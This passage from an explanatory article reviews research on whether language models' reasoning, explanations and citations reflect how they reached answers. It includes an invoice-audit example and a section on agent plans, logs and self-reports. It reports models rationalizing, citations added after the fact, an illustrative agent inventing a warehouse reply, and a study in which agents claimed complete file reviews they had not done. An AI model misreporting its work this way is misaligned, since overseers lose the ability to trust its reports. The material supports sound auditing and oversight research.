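The models relied far more on the answer line than on the reasoning above it, a weakness that was strongest in small models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed every wrong answer line that contradicted correct reasoning, while the 32-billion-parameter version followed only 1% of them. But the models in these tests were reading finished solutions. When Garcia interrupted them as they wrote their own, they seemed to need the reasoning steps.

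Cox and colleagues avoided this flaw by leaving any statement of the answer out of their misleading chains. Scalena and colleagues may not have avoided it entirely. They changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems and checked whether the final answer survived:

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survived changes before the boundary | Answer survived changes after it |
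|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier reasoning clearly mattered more, but changing half of the later numbers still altered 28% of the answers, perhaps because some of those numbers restated the answer. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers left the earlier reasoning intact when they changed the later numbers, but removed everything after the boundary when they changed the earlier ones, so the model had no later steps to help it recover.

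### Reading the answer inside the model

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. Probes can detect an answer that the model has not yet written. Cox and colleagues tested five small models on yes-or-no questions, recording the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. For each model and task, they averaged the activations from training questions that ended in "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

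w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

For a new question with activations x, the score is the cosine of the angle between x and w:

s = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

A high score predicts that the model will eventually answer "yes". The researchers evaluated the probes by AUC, which is the chance that a random question the model answers "yes" gets a higher score than a random question it answers "no". Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

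| Task | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 0.993–0.998 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 |

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. No model exceeded 0.9 on logical deduction, the task on which reasoning improved accuracy most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 65.4% on it without reasoning and 89.6% with it. Its answer on that task probably formed while it was writing.

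A probe can predict an answer from something that doesn't cause it. Cox and colleagues therefore *steered* the models by adding a multiple of w to their activations while the models wrote. This changed answers more often than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. The false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player came from this experiment. In another case, a model defended "telling on people" as appropriate by equating it with whistleblowing. In a puzzle about golfers, the same model took "Mel finished above Ada" to mean that Ada finished above Mel.

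In a sample of 200 steered replies that gave a wrong answer, a judging model found that 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them. Another 47 reasoned validly from false premises, and 40 drew an invalid conclusion from true ones. The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed some answers directly without changing an earlier belief. Steering had almost no effect on gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model.

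Probes can also detect the influence of a planted hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tried to predict when a model would follow a hint and justify its answer without mentioning the hint. A probe applied to the model's activations before the reasoning began did as well as a language model that read all of the reasoning, and a probe applied after the reasoning did better.

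### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes and forced answers to track the answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, as they reasoned. They also had another model read the reasoning so far and identify which answer, if any, it indicated. If the probe can predict the answer long before the other model can, the reasoning has not disclosed an answer the model has already reached. The paper calls such reasoning *performative*.

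On MMLU, where most questions require recall, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, while the reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 and 0.227.

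On an MMLU question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave more than 90% confidence to DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 MMLU replies, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Those replies had less than half as many reconsiderations and other changes of direction per step as the rest, so such remarks usually seem to reflect real uncertainty.

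The difficulty of a question depends on the model answering it. On MMLU, the probe could read the answer of the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 almost immediately. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

Decisions about actions can also be detected before the reasoning is written. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, probed two small reasoning models that had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a search function. The probes predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

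At the strongest setting, steering reversed 11% to 79% of decisions when the models reasoned first. In one case, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model explained that it could not play music when it wasn't steered, but under steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, was easier to steer when it reasoned first than when it didn't.

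*Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite timing in a model that could either act or abstain. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, probes predicted the model's decision about as well as a classifier that read only the text, with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68 against 0.63. By the end of the reasoning, the probes' AUC had risen to 0.976. Some of the difference may come from the cases tested. The tool benchmarks include requests that none of the available tools can meet, which a model may recognise immediately. *Why2Speak* compared decisions within the same family of cases, so it was harder for a probe to succeed just by recognising the type of request.

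### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Task | When the answer was readable or stable |
|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Simple yes-or-no judgements | Before the reasoning |
| Cox and colleagues | Logical deduction | Only partly readable before the reasoning |
| Boppana and colleagues | Recall questions | Near the start, for large models |
| Boppana and colleagues | Graduate-level science | Gradually |
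| Scalena and colleagues | Problems on which reasoning helped | From 13% to 68% of the way through, for two models |
| Garcia | Grade-school maths, small models | Rarely after the first step |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Whether to call a tool | Before the reasoning |
| *Why2Speak* | Whether to act or abstain | At the end |

How hard a question is for the particular model explains much of this pattern, but not all of it. Models often settle early on questions they can answer from memory or at a glance, and later on questions that need several steps. But Scalena and colleagues found that when a model settled depended more on its family than on the task. Gemma settled much earlier than gpt-oss-20b on the same sets of problems.

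The methods also measure different things. A probe can detect a tendency the model would not yet act on, while a forced answer shows what the model would say if it had to stop reasoning at that point. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that directly requested answers usually became correct and stayed correct only near the end of the reasoning. It warns that an answer can be readable before the model prefers it.

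A probe may also detect an option the model is about to mention rather than its final answer. If a model is about to write "this could be fraud", its activations will contain "fraud" whether or not that is its final view. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that the next option the model would mention was often a strong alternative to the final answer as an explanation for what probes were reading. It recommends training a second probe to predict the next mention, and checking that probes fail when researchers shuffle the labels. On MMLU questions with Qwen3-8B, the final answer was the stronger signal, but according to the paper, even this does not show when the model committed to it.

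By the end of the reasoning, the model has already written its explanation, and *Why2Speak* points out that the activations may simply contain information copied from it. So if a probe at that point agrees with the stated reason, that doesn't show the reason existed before the model wrote it.

### An early answer can still be overturned

An accurate early prediction of a system's verdict doesn't show that its later reasoning has no effect. Suppose a probe shows that the invoice system leans towards fraud on 100 invoices before it reasons, and the system then calls 90 of them fraudulent and clears the other 10. The probe predicted 90% of the verdicts correctly, but the reasoning prevented ten suppliers' payments from being wrongly blocked. The reasoning may also have mattered for the other 90, because the system could have found a valid order for any of them and changed its verdict.

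Such reversals happen. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' study, the decision that the probe read before the reasoning matched the one it read at the end more than 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the decisions may have changed. In one reply about a line of Python code, DeepSeek-R1 initially favoured the answer that was right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. The model switched answers after its reasoning took into account that the question specified Python 3, and the probe's prediction switched too.

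Anachronisms were the task where Cox and colleagues' models mostly kept their answers without the reasoning, but a misleading chain of reasoning changed between 52% and 78% of them. Probes had predicted those answers almost perfectly, so even a clearly readable early answer can be tentative.

Stopping early can also reduce accuracy. When Boppana and colleagues ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, the model used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy. A company could reasonably accept that loss when sorting routine invoices but not when deciding whether to accuse a supplier of fraud.

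Reasoning that leaves a model's answer unchanged may still be faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models with strong beliefs about a question mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when their beliefs were weak. A model that is sure of its answer may give its real reasons, while an unsure one may be more easily swayed by something it doesn't mention.

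To show that the reasoning didn't affect the verdict in a particular case, an auditor would have to change the reasoning and see whether the verdict stays the same. She could replace "no order exists" with "a matching order exists", remove any statement of the verdict, and let the system finish. If the verdict is still "fraudulent", the sentence about the order probably had little effect on it. But many companies keep their models' reasoning private, so she may not be able to edit it, and she cannot probe a model without access to its activations.

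### Models trained to rationalize

Training can make rationalization more common without anyone intending it. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes models trained to favour either safe or risky options through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs its trainers prefer. The models were then given written principles that demanded the opposite. They used their reasoning to justify the choices they had learned to make, and according to a judging model, they did so increasingly as training went on. In some tests, the prompt asked for the model's initial view before it went through the principles, which may have encouraged it to defend that view.

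A company could cause this by rewarding its system for blocking payments and later instructing it to give suppliers the benefit of the doubt. The system might then cite the new instruction in its reasoning and still justify blocking a payment.

Liu and colleagues deliberately created rationalizing models so they could test their measures on known cases. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples per task in which the prompt already contained the correct answer. They trained it to write the ordinary, correct derivation, using the same text they used to train a healthy model for comparison. So an auditor can't tell from even a flawless derivation whether the model needed it.

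Telling an AI to keep an open mind may not help. Peng and colleagues put the answer in the prompt and instructed the model to conceal it, but the instruction failed. They compare this failure to ironic process theory in psychology, which holds that people who try not to think of something have to keep checking for it, and so keep thinking of it. The finding may not carry over to a system that has only formed a hunch and hasn't been given the answer.

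### Tasks that need written steps

A model's written reasoning is better evidence of how it reached its answer when it can't do the task without that reasoning. Liu and colleagues chose three such tasks, including calendar arithmetic and finding the largest island on a grid. One model solved fewer than 20% of the problems without a chain of thought and more than 90% with one. When it gets such a problem right, it has probably used its written steps, because it could seldom have found the answer before writing them.

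The auditor can run the system on old invoices with all reasoning switched off, including private reasoning, if the model allows it. If its accuracy drops sharply, its correct verdicts depend on the reasoning steps. She should repeat the test when the company changes models, since a stronger model may do the same work without writing anything down.

The inference is weaker for wrong answers, because a model that cannot solve a problem without steps can still start with a guess and argue for it. Necessary steps can also be incomplete. The system might need to write out a sum to compare the invoice with an order, but whether it treats a small discrepancy as a typing error or as fraud might still depend on the supplier's name, which the steps don't mention.

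The steps may also not mean what they appear to mean. Liu and colleagues trained another model to write its reasoning in code, using a fixed codebook that replaces numerals and task-specific words. The model needs that reasoning, but a person without the codebook may misread it. To detect this, they have a different model reword the reasoning, then compare the probability of the answer before and after. Rewording should hardly change that probability if the answer depends on the plain meaning, but should lower it if the answer depends on a code.

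Another of their tests replaces the reasoning with an equally long passage about an unrelated task. A model that does just as well with the irrelevant passage may be using the extra tokens to do calculations it doesn't write out. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy. But Liu and colleagues cite later work in which researchers trained models to perform well with dots in place of reasoning.

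For the Marlow Pumps invoice, the auditor might find that the system needs written steps to match 40 line items against an order but can flag an unfamiliar supplier as suspicious without them. She could then trust its account of the line items more than its account of why the mismatch amounts to fraud. She would still have to check the sums, because a model can depend on its written steps and make mistakes in them.

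## Explanations and citations before or after the answer

An auditor who can't edit a model's reasoning or probe its activations can still test the evidence in its reply. She can use the stated reasons to predict the model's verdict on a different invoice, check whether fixing the stated problem would release the payment, or open the documents the model cites.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

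*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tests explanations by *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well they help someone predict a model's answers to variants of a question. An observer reads the original question, the model's answer and its explanation before making these predictions. A good explanation lets the observer make predictions for many variants, and those predictions are correct.

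An observer could predict some answers without any explanation, so later studies subtract those:

Gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose the system calls the Marlow Pumps invoice fraudulent because the bank account has changed and no order exists. The auditor prepares 100 variants of the invoice, such as one with the old account but still no order, and asks a colleague to predict the system's verdicts. The colleague gets 70 right after seeing only the original invoice and verdict, and 82 after also seeing the explanation, a gain of 12 percentage points.

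A colleague who already gets 70% right has only 30 points left to gain. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Here that is 12/30, or 40%. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks such as deciding whether a patient has heart disease. The variants were mostly real records that differed from the original in one or two features, such as the patient's age. Five models, some of them among the 18 tested, acted as observers. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 4 to 11 points, which was 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

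Explanations that other models wrote for the same answers helped less than the model's own, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have information about their own decision rules that an outsider can't work out from the case. GPT-4o's reports of how it weighed the attributes of condos also reflected such information.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, on the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. A reader of the first reply would not have suspected that sex mattered. This case wasn't typical, however. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the variant changed education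 or occupation, but not if it changed sex or race.

### Reasons before and after the verdict

Mayne and colleagues varied the order of answer and explanation at random, so their main results don't show which order helps more. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared the two directly. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. Three small models answered the first question and explained themselves, either before or after the answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to the second question. The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added to its rate of exactly correct predictions:

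| | Answer, then explanation | Reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.2 | 24.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.8 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.5 | 22.3 |

The gap was similar when DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions for Llama, at 1.6 points against 17.9.

But the reasoning may have helped by revealing what was in the passage. The prompts printed in the paper give GPT-5-mini both questions and the first answer, but not the passage. In one example, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and GPT-5-mini guessed that the model would answer 1890. After reading the reasoning, where the model noted that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable. It could have used that fact about the passage to predict any competent model's answer.

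Hong and Roth checked for this by using one model's reasoning to predict another's answers:

| Reasoning written by | Gain in predicting Llama | Gain in predicting Mistral | Gain in predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Each model's own reasoning best predicted its answers, but another model's reasoning always came within 1.2 points. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the task, as Hong and Roth also conclude.

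The comparison between the two orders is also not like for like. The reasoning-first prompt told the model to cite evidence step by step, while the answer-first prompt asked for one to three sentences, and the reasoning was 20% to 74% longer than the explanations. For Llama, presenting a random sentence from the passage as the model's evidence gave a gain of 4.5 points, more than the gain from the explanation Llama wrote after its answer.

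The same researchers found no such advantage in an earlier experiment without passages. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) used yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. With a weaker model as the observer, reasoning written before the answer added 30.2 points and explanations written afterwards added 31.5. With a stronger model, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6. Explanations also helped human observers. The two experiments used different models and kinds of question, but the results are what one would expect if much of the gap in the later experiment came from the hidden passage.

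The company's auditor already has the invoice and the purchasing records, so she learns nothing about the system from reasons that merely repeat them. For a fair test, the colleague who predicts the verdicts should have these documents both with and without the explanation.

### True reasons that lead to bad advice

People who are refused something often want to know what to change. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studies language models that explain refusals made by fixed rules. The explanation always comes after the decision, and a computer can check exactly whether acting on it would work.

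In one case, a family applying for American public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough to exclude them under the rules. Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that their assets exceeded $100,000 and cited the right regulation, but it didn't mention the home. If the family brought their assets below the limit and applied again, they would still be refused for owning a home.

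Arunkumar calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. He defines a reason as a minimal set of facts that guarantees the refusal, whatever else is true. To reverse the decision, the person has to change at least one fact in every such set. Citing a single reason is therefore enough only if it shares a fact with every other reason.

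Suppose the company blocks any payment that fails even one check. A letter telling Marlow Pumps that its bank account has changed would be true, but confirming the account would not release the money while the order was missing. The system's original plan blocks a payment only if two checks fail. Under that rule, the supplier could fix either problem and get paid, as long as the pumps had arrived.

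Arunkumar tested 20 models on seven sets of rules. Of the 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one reason for a refusal with several possible grounds, 37% would have left the person still refused after acting on them. The five commercial models gave recourse-valid explanations for 92% to 99% of these refusals, while open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters did so for 23% to 70%. Letting four open models reason before writing the explanation raised their scores from 40–77% to 89–99%. So reasoning first can help even when the decision is already fixed, because the model still has to work out which facts to mention. But when a refusal had four or more separate reasons, six of the nine models that were commercial or reasoned first still scored below 80%.

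Checking whether the reasons were true did not catch these failures. Three AI judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct. Their ratings barely distinguished useful explanations from useless ones, with an AUC of 0.56 to 0.62 (0.5 is guessing). When asked whether changing the stated facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUC of 0.97, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67.

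The best simple remedy was to ask the model for every rule that caused the refusal. This raised the scores of all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking three small models what the person should change made almost no difference. Even a recourse-valid explanation may not specify which change the person should make. When Arunkumar applied exactly the changes those three models proposed, only 17% to 21% of their explanations led to approval. A company that decides by fixed rules can test explanations this way before it sends a letter.

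### Three ways to attach a citation

Suppose the auditor asks the system whether Marlow Pumps may change its bank details by email. The system has the contract, the company's payment policy and two years of correspondence. It could attach citations to its answer in three ways.

- **Quotations first.** The system copies out the passages that bear on the question, and software discards any that don't match the documents. The system sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence it plans to write. It then writes each sentence from its group, which becomes the citation.
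- **Citing while writing.** The system reads the documents and starts to answer. After each sentence, it adds the number of a document or a short quotation, then goes on to the next.
- **Searching afterwards.** The system writes the whole answer without citations. Software splits it into claims, searches the documents for each one, and attaches the closest match.

Most methods that draw on outside sources retrieve them before the model answers. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) classifies 58% of such methods this way and 18% as searching afterwards. But retrieving documents doesn't commit the model to using them. Unless the system records which passages it has chosen, there is no commitment to compare with the answer.

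Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, introduced the quotations-first method. They had people compare it with citing while writing, using Google's Gemini model for both:

| | Quotations first | Citing while writing |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions: sentences fully supported | 94.4% | 87.6% |
| Answers to questions: time to check | 35 seconds | 59 seconds |
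| Summaries: sentences fully supported | 79.9% | 89.3% |
| Summaries: time to check | 22 seconds | 47 seconds |

The system that cited while writing pointed to whole documents. This gave the checkers more to read but also more places to find support, which may explain its better score on summaries. When the system chose quotations first, the checkers found 109 sentences that were not fully supported. About 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details were often right next to the quoted passage. The system had access to the surrounding text as it wrote, because the researchers had highlighted the chosen passages without removing the rest. If the company wants the quotations to limit what the system can use, it has to remove the rest of the documents before the writing starts. Even then, the system could add information from its training.

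### How searching afterwards compares

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with adding citations afterwards. It tested both approaches on four data sets, using the same 8-billion-parameter model for nearly every method. Searching afterwards usually found more of the right sources. On one set of questions, the most advanced method that cited afterwards found 75% of the right sources, while its counterpart that cited during writing found 37%. Human reviewers judged every claim properly supported in 78% of the responses with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing.

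On the fact-checking task, citing while writing scored 94% for citation correctness, against 75% for citing afterward, but it covered only 27% of the right sources, against 74%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the paper's definition of correctness already includes the share of right sources found, and a score of 94% would require finding at least 89% of them. The most advanced methods also differed in more than the order of writing and citing. Giving the model a search tool mattered more than the order, raising the correctness of citations made while writing from 27% to 77% on the same task.

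A system can find the right document and still quote the wrong part of it. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had models follow each claim with a document's identifier and an exact quotation. They scored the choice of document and the choice of passage separately, each out of 100. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B scored 33.9 for documents and 12.8 for passages. Its quotations were often a few words off, and when software replaced them with the closest text in the cited document, the passage score rose to 61.9.

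Writing the answer first and searching afterwards did better still on those questions, scoring 93.7 for documents and 75.1 for passages. But the questions came with fewer than two documents each on average, so there were few to choose from. On biomedical questions with five documents each, the same method scored only 47.4 for documents and 16.8 for passages. The best passage score on the biomedical questions was 44.0, from a method that cited while writing and used models specially trained to do so.

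### Selective reading and selective searching

On the biomedical questions, Yeginbergen and colleagues also found that 81.8% of citations pointed to the first two of the five documents. A system that read the contract this way might quote its opening clauses and miss an amendment at the back of the file. If the system gives its quotations first, the auditor can see this before she reads an answer that might persuade her. She can ask why it quoted nothing from the amendment and have it choose again. But the list shows only what the system selected, and the system may have read the amendment and rejected it for a good reason.

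A poor selection of quotations also limits the answer, because a system that follows the procedure can't use the amendment if it didn't quote it. Slobodkin and colleagues measured how much answers overlapped with reference answers. Selecting quotations before answering raised the score from 33.1 to 38.6 for Gemini, but lowered it from 32.2 to 24.7 for a much smaller model that they had trained for the task.

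Searching afterwards avoids this risk because the answer is already finished, so a bad search can't change it. The company can also improve or replace the search without changing the system that answers. It could even give the finished answer to a different model or a person to do the search, since neither would be biased toward a draft it had written.

Searching only for support is risky because the search will usually find some. Two years of correspondence probably contain a sentence that seems to back almost any claim about Marlow Pumps, just as a researcher who tests 20 outcomes will probably find one that looks significant. The auditor should therefore extend the search to passages that contradict each claim, and keep a record of both kinds.

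### Support without origin

A document can support a claim that the model didn't get from it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model may know the answer from training, write "Berlin", and then cite a retrieved document that contains the same answer. The citation is *correct* because the document supports the claim. The paper calls it *faithful* only if the document also helped cause the claim. The reader sees the same sentence and citation either way.

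A citation found by searching after the answer is written can't describe how the model reached that answer, unless the model had already seen the source. A citation made during writing might describe it, but isn't guaranteed to. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model designed to cite its sources. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, added it to a different document, and asked the question again. If the model now cited that document for the phrase, they took this as a sign that the model was matching words. The model cited the altered document 57% of the time when the document was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time when it was unrelated to the question.

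Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still available.

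This happened for 14.0% and 14.8% of cited sentences on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third such set, and 2.9% on questions based on other web text. These rates are much lower than the 57% for Command R+, but the two experiments used different models and counting methods.

Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often the model cited the same document without the added phrase. This baseline matters most when the phrase goes into a document that the answer already cites for something else. In that case the baseline was 100%, because the researchers had chosen documents that the model already cited. With the phrase added, the model cited the document for any purpose 79% to 90% of the time, which would look like widespread rationalization without the baseline.

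Three search systems built on the same model did no better, although their developers had trained them with rewards for correct answers. Those rewards were the same whether or not the citation was faithful. One of the systems was slightly worse on the web questions. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about 7 percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

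A citation that moves shows that the model is sensitive to wording, but not where the answer came from. Qwen may have answered from the passage about Ledger, then chosen the citation carelessly. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the added words were in the cartoon summary, so a model told to answer only from the passages could cite that summary without breaking the instruction.

### When the origin matters

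If the auditor only wants to know whether Marlow Pumps may change its bank details by email, she can read the cited clause. It doesn't matter whether the system found the clause before or after it answered, as long as the clause is current and nothing else in the contract overrides it.

She needs to know the origin if she can't easily judge the support herself. Wallat and colleagues name law and medicine as fields where sources are complex and readers may trust a plausible citation too much. The origin also matters if the company is allowed to use only certain grounds. If the supplier's name led the system to block the payment, finding a valid clause afterwards doesn't make that decision fair, and the system may treat the next supplier with a similar name the same way.

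To test where the answer came from, she could change "by post" to "by email" in a copy of the contract and run the system again. If it still answers that email isn't allowed and cites the altered clause, it probably didn't get its answer from that clause. If the answer changes, the clause affected it. If the answer stays the same but the system now cites the payment policy, the result is harder to interpret, because the system may have used the clause the first time and found other evidence once the clause changed.

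The origin also matters when a source turns out to be wrong. Suppose the company discovers that the contract on file was outdated and wants to review every payment the system blocked because of it. A search for decisions that cite the contract would include some that didn't depend on it, and miss others that did but cite something else.

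## Plans stated before acting and reports written afterwards

A citation can lead an auditor to the right document, but it doesn't show what the system did with it. This limitation matters more when the system is an agent that searches records, sends messages and blocks payments over many steps before it replies. The auditor then needs to know which steps the agent took and whether they matched its stated plan.

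### Three records of the same work

An agent may write a plan before it starts and a self-report when it finishes. Meanwhile, the software that runs the agent can keep a *log* of its actions, with an entry each time it opens a file, runs a command or sends a message. For Marlow Pumps, the records might look like this:

| Plan | Log | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the account numbers | Opened the supplier file | The account number has changed |
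| Search for an order | Searched the orders for "Marlowe Pumps" | No order exists |
| Ask the warehouse about delivery | (no entry) | The warehouse has no record of delivery |
| Block the payment if two checks fail | Blocked the payment | Blocked the payment after three failed checks |

Comparing the log with the plan shows that the agent never asked the warehouse, and comparing it with the report shows that the agent made up the warehouse's answer. An auditor who had only the plan and the report would probably be reassured, because the two agree with each other.

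The log matters most because the agent doesn't write it, though the company also has to store it where the agent can't edit it. The log doesn't show why the agent blocked the payment. The plan may not show that either, since a model can decide to use a tool before it writes any reasoning.

Recent agents often report work that their logs show they didn't do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent received a single distinctive line of it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. The prompts had asked the agents to say how they scoped the review, and the files were short enough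 for each model to read all at once.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

### How developers oversee agents

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Before giving an agent a task, the developers set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete. Many also drafted a plan with the agent, because they found it easier to settle the design early than to change the code later.

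They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Some had found that an agent on the wrong track didn't recover when they corrected it, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. They discussed reviewing the finished work more than any other kind of oversight.

In those reviews, several developers assumed the agent had followed its plan. One said "I just look at the plan" and didn't care what happened in between. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. A plan is much quicker to read than hundreds of lines of code, but reading it can replace reading the code only if the agent followed it.

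The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need for live monitoring.

### Scoring an agent against a plan it was given

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely agents follow a plan, using 21,120 attempts by four models to fix bugs in real software. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. The other seven settings removed the plan, dropped either of two phases, added either of two kinds of phase, changed the order, or repeated the standard plan every five steps.

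They scored each attempt from 0 to 1:

Compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at least once. The order score is the size of the largest set of phases whose first occurrences follow the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the sum of that number and the number of kinds of unplanned step.

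One agent started by trying to reproduce the bug, looked for the relevant code only at step 5, patched it at step 8 and validated the patch at step 10. It covered all four phases, so its coverage was 1. Three of the four came in the right order, which gives 0.75. If it took no unplanned kinds of step, its fidelity was also 1:

Compliance = (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91

That is a high score for an agent that wrote tests before looking at the code and whose patch failed. An agent that skipped both reproduction and validation would still score 0.63. The score also doesn't measure quality, so a useless test counts as much as a good one.

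Following the plan was associated with success for only some models. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed it more closely in the attempts that fixed the bug, while DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference. GPT-5 mini followed it slightly less closely in successful attempts, because it often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems and kept closer to the plan on hard ones.

Still, all four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, and reminding them of it every five steps raised their success rates. The reminders probably work because the plan otherwise gets buried under error messages and file contents.

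Models generally did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduced the bug when they had no plan. When the plan listed every phase except reproduction, they reproduced the bug less often and their success rates fell. Leaving a step out of a plan may therefore work like an instruction to skip it. DeepSeek-R1's results exaggerate the harm, because in 349 attempts where the plan left out reproduction, it wrote its commands in a format the software couldn't run.

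Adding a sensible step to the plan could also hurt performance. DeepSeek-V3 did worse when the plan began with running the project's existing tests, perhaps because the long test output distracted it from finding the bug.

The researchers supplied all these plans, so the scores measure how well agents follow instructions. An agent that writes its own plan makes a different kind of commitment, which it might keep more often or less often.

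### What agents do with their own plans

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. In 2,646 of them, the agent stated a plan that the researchers could compare with its log. On average, agents did not carry out 27.7% of the steps they planned.

That figure is rough. The researchers sorted all steps into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, so an agent that planned to edit one file but edited another could count as having kept its plan. The figure could also be off in the other direction, because they used a model to extract the plans, and in a manual check about a fifth of the extracted steps were not in the agent's text.

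Departing from the plan didn't predict whether a developer would later change or remove the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). This is only weak evidence that departures are harmless, because developers can miss bad code and rewrite good code for other reasons.

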